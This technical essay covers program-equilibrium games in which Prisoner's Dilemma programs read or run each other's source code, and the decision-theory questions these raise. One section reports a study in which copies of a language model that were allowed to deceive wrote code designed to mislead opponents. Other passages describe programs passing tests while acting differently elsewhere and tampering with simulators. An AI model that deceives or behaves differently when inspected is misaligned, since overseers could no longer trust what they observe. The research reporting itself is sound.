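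Quinn's program came first in the reruns. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it more than once would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1.

By one participant's count, four entries chose at random. Three others always cooperated, so at least a third of the entries made no real use of the code they received. Many of the rest ran their opponents, which worked badly against the random ones, because a random program that cooperates in a test run may still defect in the match. One entry ran its opponent twice against a disguised program that always defects, and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. An opponent that tosses a coin cooperates both times in a quarter of cases, and in those cases the test doesn't distinguish it from one that always cooperates.

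Running code also led to programming errors. One author adapted PrudentBot by replacing its proof search with test runs. His program gave each opponent a substitute for Scheme's `eval` command, which runs code. The substitute failed when opponents used it in the usual way, so his program crashed whenever it ran an opponent that ran other programs.

The entry that came last searched its opponent's source for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", which suggest that a program copies itself, runs other programs or sets timers. It cooperated with selbram's program, which contained the word "quine" and defected against it. It would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, because such a program contains none of the three words.

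An exact comparison like CliqueBot's would have been useless, since no program played itself and the rules forbade copying another entry's code. Before the tournament, one commenter suggested that players start their programs with the same 117 characters and cooperate with any program that began the same way. Another objected that a program could include those characters and still defect. One entrant tried to recognise his own program by a marker word, and after the tournament he invited anyone entering a rematch against the same programs to include that word in their code. Looser checks like these allow the rest of the code to differ, but they also accept any program that contains the right text, even one that defects.

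A group of entrants in *The Darwin Game* (2020), a later LessWrong tournament with a different game, did rely on checking each other's code. One member betrayed the group, submitted a different program, and won. Running an opponent's code was also dangerous. According to *The Darwin Game*, one entry could tamper with a program that was simulating it and make that program choose zero on every turn. The readers in the five test worlds avoid this problem only because we assumed that `run` returns a result and has no other effect.

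### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can read a program without running it or searching for a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well these models predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the correct answers by running the programs.

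The researchers also tested how much the models relied on wording by replacing the names of the strategies, and then all the names in the code, with meaningless ones. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 Nano were told to reason step by step before answering, while o4-mini does this by default.

| Model | Original names | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
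|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices, which had also caused trouble in the Scheme tournament.

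Replacing every name would make an exact comparison fail, but it lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, the best model tested, by less than four percentage points. This kind of reader therefore responds mostly to what the code does. But even with the original names, o4-mini was wrong about one program in eight. Unlike DUPOC, a language model isn't guaranteed to defect against a defector. The models tested are now old, so these figures don't show what current ones can do.

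The benchmark's question was also narrow. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates will both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. A reader deciding whether it can safely defect needs to tell the two programs apart, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it can.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies wrote a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. Each program could inspect its opponent's current code during the game. Before writing a new program, each copy of the model could also read its opponent's program from the previous stage.

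The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the remaining stages, the model still responded to its opponent, but mainly by rewriting its own program between games. Only 9.9% of the strategies in those stages showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which look only at the opponent's past moves. Over ten rounds, programs can reward and punish each other without reading any code, so it is hard to attribute their cooperation to the visible code.

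The researchers told some copies of the model only to earn as much as possible, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third group to deceive. The copies allowed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, made these classifications with access to each copy's description of its own strategy.

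Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which objective would spread in a population where types that earn more than average become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type, depending on where it started. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the type that only tried to earn as much as possible always took over. The researchers caution that the model may have learned about such strategies from its training data, and that their experiments involved only two players at a time.

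### Seeing only how similar two programs are

CliqueBot's comparison has two possible outcomes, same or different. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied games in which programs receive a single number that measures how different they are. The number could come from a mediator who wants to encourage cooperation.

In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

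Suppose both players choose a threshold of 1. The difference is then 0 and the error is at most 1, so both programs always cooperate. Now suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often:

1. The difference is now 0.1. Her program cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time.
2. The other program cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time.
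3. With the payoffs used here, she gets 2 whenever the other program cooperates, plus 1 whenever her own defects. Her average is 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2, exactly what she had before.

So she gains nothing. If cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, changing the original threshold would get her 2.9 instead of 3. A small difference between the programs makes them cooperate somewhat less often, whereas two CliqueBots that differ at all stop cooperating.

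Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that similarity scores can support any outcome that gives each player at least her threat point, if someone chooses the right way to measure similarity. Even a two-valued score is enough, and the proof uses one that is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise. This measure is as fragile as CliqueBot because it makes the same exact comparison that CliqueBot makes within the program.

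Such a measure need not match any ordinary idea of similarity. For example, it can support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two times out of three. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets about 1.33 and the second about 2.33. In the proof's construction, the two players' programs count as the same even though they differ, but two copies of the first player's program count as different.

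A second theorem rules out such lopsided results under more natural conditions. It covers games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players have the same options and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other does. The similarity measure must treat the players alike and must not count any program as more similar to another program than to its own copy. A player must also be able to play whatever she likes while appearing as different from her opponent as the measure allows. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium whose outcome can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. The idea is that a player who earned less could do better by submitting a copy of her opponent's program.

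The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma that allowed different degrees of cooperation. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and mutual defection −5. The similarity score compared how the networks responded to sample inputs, so two networks with different parameters could still count as similar. The networks took turns training to do better against each other.

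None of the 26 runs that started from random networks led to mutual cooperation, and their average payoff was −5.26. This is unsurprising, because a network gains by cooperating only if its opponent already rewards similarity. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against both copies of itself and random networks, which taught it to cooperate with similar opponents and defect against different ones. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

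Much of the cooperation came from the practice stage. The networks cooperated almost fully after it, but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. The experiment therefore shows that some cooperation based on similarity can survive further training, but it doesn't show that networks would discover it on their own.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical problems of the agent's own perspective by analysing the choices of the programs' designers. They therefore use the game theorists' counterfactual, in which a player submits a different program, and don't test it against other counterfactuals.

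### Partial information about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They began with the case where programs have full access to each other's code, and settled the open question of what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD with the same budget. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects.

Swapping C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, so one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates and gets the lowest payoff.

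Some other matches remain unsettled. In one, DUPOC plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own budget, that a search with the same budget fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, even though it is easy to see that the two texts differ.

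Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs in their experiments, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two constant programs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. With full access to the code, the game had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9.

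The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful programs become more common. The results of two matches between programs in the library depend on the open question about short proofs. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation under one assumption about that question, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

In the model of partial information, each program received a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's source code. It worked out which candidates it would cooperate with and added up their probabilities. It cooperated if the total reached a fixed level, called its caution. Suppose DUPOC's list gives a 70% chance that its opponent is another DUPOC and a 30% chance that it is a program that always defects. DUPOC would cooperate only with the other DUPOC, so the total is 0.7, and it cooperates at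 a caution level of 0.6 but defects at 0.8.

A theorem describes when such information makes no difference. Suppose each player can always find a program that takes a different action but looks the same to her opponent's program. The opponent's program can't respond to a change it doesn't detect, so the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a reader that sees only how a program behaves in certain tests, which the program can pass while acting differently elsewhere.

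In the example with a single quotation at the beginning, no program could earn 3 by defecting while its reader saw a familiar cooperator. If readers can't tell a defector from that cooperator, a player can submit a program that earns 3 this way.

In the experiments, the amount of information varied from 0, which revealed nothing about the opponent's identity, to 1, which revealed exactly which program it was. The information was based on how similar the programs were in either behaviour or code. In both cases, full cooperation appeared suddenly once there was enough information. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

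More cautious programs needed more information to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, they needed an information level of 0.14 with clues about behaviour and 0.07 with clues about code. At a caution level of 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, so clues of either kind had to identify the opponent exactly.

Similarity of code worked well, even though exact comparison is fragile, because the library contained only eight fixed programs. A clue about a program's code was therefore also a clue about which of the eight it was and how it would act. Outside such a library, someone could write a defector whose code closely resembles DUPOC's, or a cooperator whose code looks like none of the eight. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information always makes more outcomes stable, since it changes what programs do as well as what they can detect.

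## Where the views part

The table shows what each method recommends in the five test worlds. The number in brackets is what an agent earns by following the advice, which may differ from what it expected. The agent's text is longer than any constant program, and the readers in Worlds 3 and 4 store its fingerprint. In World 5, a text is "easy" if a full record of its run fits within the reader's budget, and "hard" if no proof of its result fits.

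| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5, easy text | World 5, hard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-only rewriting | Return 2 (1) | Defect (1) | Defect (1) | Defect (3) | Defect (1) | Defect (1) |
| Result-everywhere rewriting | Return 2 (1) | Cooperate (2) | Cooperate (2) | Defect (3) | Undefined: cooperate (2) or defect (1) | Undefined: cooperate (0) or defect (1) |
| Full rewriting with constant programs | Return 1 (0) | Cooperate (2) | Defect (1) | Defect (3) | Cooperate (2) | Cooperate (0) |
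| Full rewriting by a small edit | Return 2 (1) | Cooperate (2) | Undefined: cooperate (2) or defect (1) | Undefined: cooperate (2) or defect (3) | Cooperate (2) | Defect (1) |
| Deduction without rewriting | Return 2 (1) | Cooperate (2) | Cooperate (2) | Defect (3) | Cooperate (2) | Defect (1) |

Result-everywhere rewriting gives no answer in World 5 until someone decides whether a proof search depends on the agent's result. The small edit gives no answer in Worlds 3 and 4 because it favours whatever the agent already expects to do. Its other entries could change with different replacement text. The last row assumes the agent finds no spurious proofs. Text-only rewriting has no row because it never varies the action.

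Call-only rewriting favors defecting in World 3 because it holds the reader's move fixed. Constant programs also favor defecting there, but because they give the reader unfamiliar source code.

### Is the text fixed or still open?

In World 1, a designer who can submit any program should choose `return 1`, while an agent with a longer text should return 2. Both answers are right, because the designer is choosing the text itself, while the agent can only choose what its existing text returns.

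Cole Wyeth draws a similar distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. As he explains in a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, action theory is about choosing the best action. Policy theory is about choosing the best decision procedure when the environment may read that procedure directly. Agent theory also accounts for how the agent is physically built and for its limited computing power. Wyeth doesn't think anyone has found a general solution for policy theory.

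People sometimes assume an agent has an option that only its designer has. In a discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), participants considered an employer who won't hire a causal decision theorist because he would steal from her house. One participant asked why the theorist could "decide to follow FDT" if he had no other way to commit himself to honesty. If he could make that decision before the employer chose whom to hire, causal decision theory would recommend it too.

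In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action. This supposition isn't mathematically impossible, but like view three, it leaves open which program of that kind the agent would be.

Abram Demski warns against resolving every such dispute by saying that the two sides are answering different questions. In *Coherent Care*, he discusses Transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind even when the large one is empty. The agent sees that the large box is empty. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, it should take the small box, because some money is better than none. But an agent programmed to leave the small box behind even then finds the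 large one full.

Some philosophers think the two answers don't conflict, since one is about the best action and the other about the best policy. Demski replies that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't make these decisions work against each other.

This objection is stronger in Transparent Newcomb than in World 1. The designer in World 1 can submit `return 1` without disputing what a longer program should return. In Transparent Newcomb, the two sides disagree about what the same program should do when it sees an empty box.

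Even if its source code is fixed, an agent may have some control over how readable it is. Against a reader with a time limit, such as Howard's limit of N steps, an agent that stops thinking early and returns C gets 2, while one that exceeds the limit gets at most 1. The agent would have to realise quickly that deciding early is better, perhaps after practising on smaller problems of the same kind.

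To settle which rule an agent should follow, we would need to specify a class of problems and a measure of success, then prove that one rule does best on that class. This is easy for a designer choosing from a finite list of programs that all finish. If she measures success by the payoff of the program she submits, she can't do better than to try them all and pick the best.

Demski proposes testing an agent's decision procedure by inserting it into different problems and measuring its average payoff. A problem may call the procedure several times but can't read its source code, so World 2 is again the only one of the five that fits this test.

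We could extend the class by storing the fingerprints only after inserting the agent. The table above compares the methods in this way, since the readers in Worlds 3 and 4 recognise whichever agent is playing. The best action in each of these worlds is then the same for every agent. We would still need a proof that one rule finds the best action throughout the class. The class also can't include every fair problem, because Fallenstein showed that every theory does badly on some fair problem.

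### Where did the reader's information come from?

The reader in World 4 checks whether a fingerprint is on a list. In World 6, the reader does the same, but a registrar has compiled the list by running the agent's text:

```
def registrar(text):
    if run(text) == "C":
        return {fingerprint(text)}
    return set()

def world_6():
    text = source(agent)
    approved = registrar(text)
    move = "C" if fingerprint(text) in approved else "D"
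    return payoff(agent(), move)
```

If the agent cooperates in the registrar's test, the registrar returns a list containing the agent's fingerprint. Otherwise, it returns an empty list. The agent takes no input, so it can't cooperate in the test and then defect in the game.

The advice depends on whether we hold the list fixed:

| | Forecast for cooperating | Forecast for defecting | Advice | Payoff received |
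|---|---|---|---|---|
| List fixed, with the agent on it | 2 | 3 | Defect | 1 |
| List fixed, without the agent | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| Listing follows the agent's result | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 |

In the first row, the agent expects to earn 3 by defecting. But if it defects, the registrar sees this and leaves it off the list, so the reader defects too and the agent earns 1. No program can earn 3 in World 6. In the last row, changing the agent's result in the counterfactual also changes what the registrar sees. The agent cooperates, gets onto the list and earns 2.

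Holding the list fixed can also leave an agent with less than it could have earned even when its forecast is correct. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent if what the agent expects matches what happens, and he thinks it unfair to blame a decision theory for acting on false information. This could excuse the agent in the first row if someone had told it that it was on the list. It doesn't excuse the agent in the second row, which expects to be left off the list and correctly forecasts a payoff of 1, but could have earned 2.

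Result-everywhere rewriting gives the right answer here if its graph includes the registrar's run, and deduction does if the agent can read the registrar's code. Full rewriting also gives the right answer, with either constant programs or a small edit, because the registrar tests whatever program it receives. Call-only rewriting gives the wrong answer, which is to defect.

Comparing fingerprints can therefore give information about behaviour. World 6 is fair, since every program that cooperates earns 2 and every program that defects earns 1. World 4 isn't fair, although its reader makes the same check. We couldn't tell the two worlds apart from the finished list and the reader's code alone.

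If we don't know where a list came from, we can assign probability *r* to a registrar testing the agent and 1 − *r* to the agent going on the list automatically. A program that cooperates earns 2 either way. A program that defects earns 1 if a registrar tests it and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is better if *r* is above one half.

The answer becomes more controversial if the agent learns before acting that it is on the list. Suppose that the registrar tests what the agent would do in that situation, and that *r* is 0.8. The agent may reason that if it defects, no registrar can have tested it, so it will earn 3. This is correct, but a program that reasons this way gets onto the list only when nobody tests it, so it earns 1.4 on average, compared with 2 for a program that cooperates. As in Transparent Newcomb, the best action given what the agent has seen is part of a policy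 that earns less overall.

Fourny quotes a maxim of Dupuy's that supports cooperating: people should never do something they would have been unable to do if others had anticipated it. An agent that defects while on the list breaks this maxim, because a registrar who anticipated the defection would have kept the agent off it. But this doesn't show that the maxim is right when nobody anticipated the defection.

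Settling the question would require a class of problems that specifies how readers got their information, or at least the probability of each possible history. It would also require a measure of success that specifies when to average. If we average before the registrar's test, cooperating is better when *r* is 0.8, but among agents already on the list, those that defect earn more.

Demski favours averaging over the whole problem. He argues that for any problem in which the agent's expectations about what it will observe are accurate, updateless decision theory defines a procedure that does best. But the procedure needs the probabilities from before the agent observes anything, which the problem doesn't provide, so the theory doesn't supply one procedure that is best for every such problem. Causal and evidential decision theory don't need these probabilities, but they do best on fewer problems.

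### Can we always tell comparing from running?

Suppose a reader looks up the agent's result in a table:

```
def reader_7(text):
    return RESULTS.get(fingerprint(text), "D")
```

`RESULTS` is a table that stores each text's result alongside its fingerprint. Someone filled it in before the game by running all the texts. During the game, the reader looks up the agent's fingerprint and plays the stored letter, or D if the fingerprint isn't there.

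This reader only compares fingerprints, but for every text in the table it makes the same move as the reader in World 2, which runs the text. Programmers often store results to avoid repeating a calculation, and they don't usually think this changes what a program does. It would be strange if an agent should cooperate when the computer repeats a calculation but defect when the computer looks up the stored result.

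There are also intermediate cases. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 steps. A reader could store the state of the program after 999 steps and run only the last one. If we say that this reader runs the agent but the table doesn't, result-everywhere rewriting recommends cooperating with this reader and defecting against the table. Because of a single step, an agent that did this would earn 2 in one case and 1 in the other.

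In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill objects more generally that, under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, arbitrarily small changes to the world can change what it is rational to do. We can avoid the jump in this example by counting the earlier run that produced the stored result. But then we need to know where the table came from, because the same table would not depend on the agent's result if someone had filled it in by guessing.

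We also need to know which earlier calculations count. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision theory, all instantiations of a function change together. If a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, this includes too many calculations. An agent without inputs that returns C would then compute the same function as `return "C"`, so supposing that the agent returns D would mean supposing that `return "C"` also returns D.

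If we instead require the same sequence of steps, we exclude translations of the agent into other programming languages and programs that read its source code and prove what it returns. The FairBots of Barasz and colleagues, for example, can cooperate without running each other or having identical code.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing your algorithm would also change your brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of you. MacAskill goes further and argues that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. This is less of a problem for the test worlds, because the rules of Python determine exactly what each program does. But those rules don't determine which other programs should change when we suppose that the agent's program returns something else.

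With deduction, the agent doesn't have to classify the reader, but its choice still depends on how much of the history the world program contains. If the world program contains the code that fills in the table, the agent can prove that the stored letter will match its own result, so it cooperates and earns 2.

Now suppose the world program contains only the finished table. If the stored letter is C, the agent deduces that defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the letter is D, it deduces that defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The agent defects in both cases, so the only correct entry is D, and the agent earns 1. Fourny describes predictions that people learn about in advance as fixed-point problems, because the prediction must still be correct after they respond to it. Here the only fixed point is mutual defection.

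For some classes of problems, we don't need to decide whether a reader compares source code or runs it. One such class is all Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the reader's move is guaranteed, by whatever method, to match the output of any source code the agent's designer could submit. If we measure success by the payoff received, cooperating is provably best in this class, because every program that cooperates earns 2 and every program that defects earns 1.

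For a wider class, there may be no best rule. Consider two worlds whose readers can search for proofs of any length. The first pays the agent 1 if there is a proof that it returns C, and the second pays 1 if there is a proof that it returns D. Each world pays nothing otherwise. A constant program can win in either world, but we want one rule that can read the world program and win in both. Suppose the rule chooses only by checking which statements have proofs, using the same axioms as the readers. It can't win in both worlds:

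1. If the axioms were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof. All the rule's searches would succeed in both worlds, so it would return the same letter in both.
2. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 1. If they also proved that the rule returns C in the first world and D in the second, they would prove their own consistency.
3. Consistent axioms of this kind can't do that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. At least one of the two proofs is therefore missing, and the rule gets nothing in that world.

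This result depends on how strong the readers' axioms are. The discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* covers readers whose axioms also imply that the weaker axioms are consistent. For these readers, the argument above fails, and one rule can win in both worlds. But stronger axioms don't guarantee a best rule in general, and the post describes another problem in which a constant program does better than a version of updateless decision theory.
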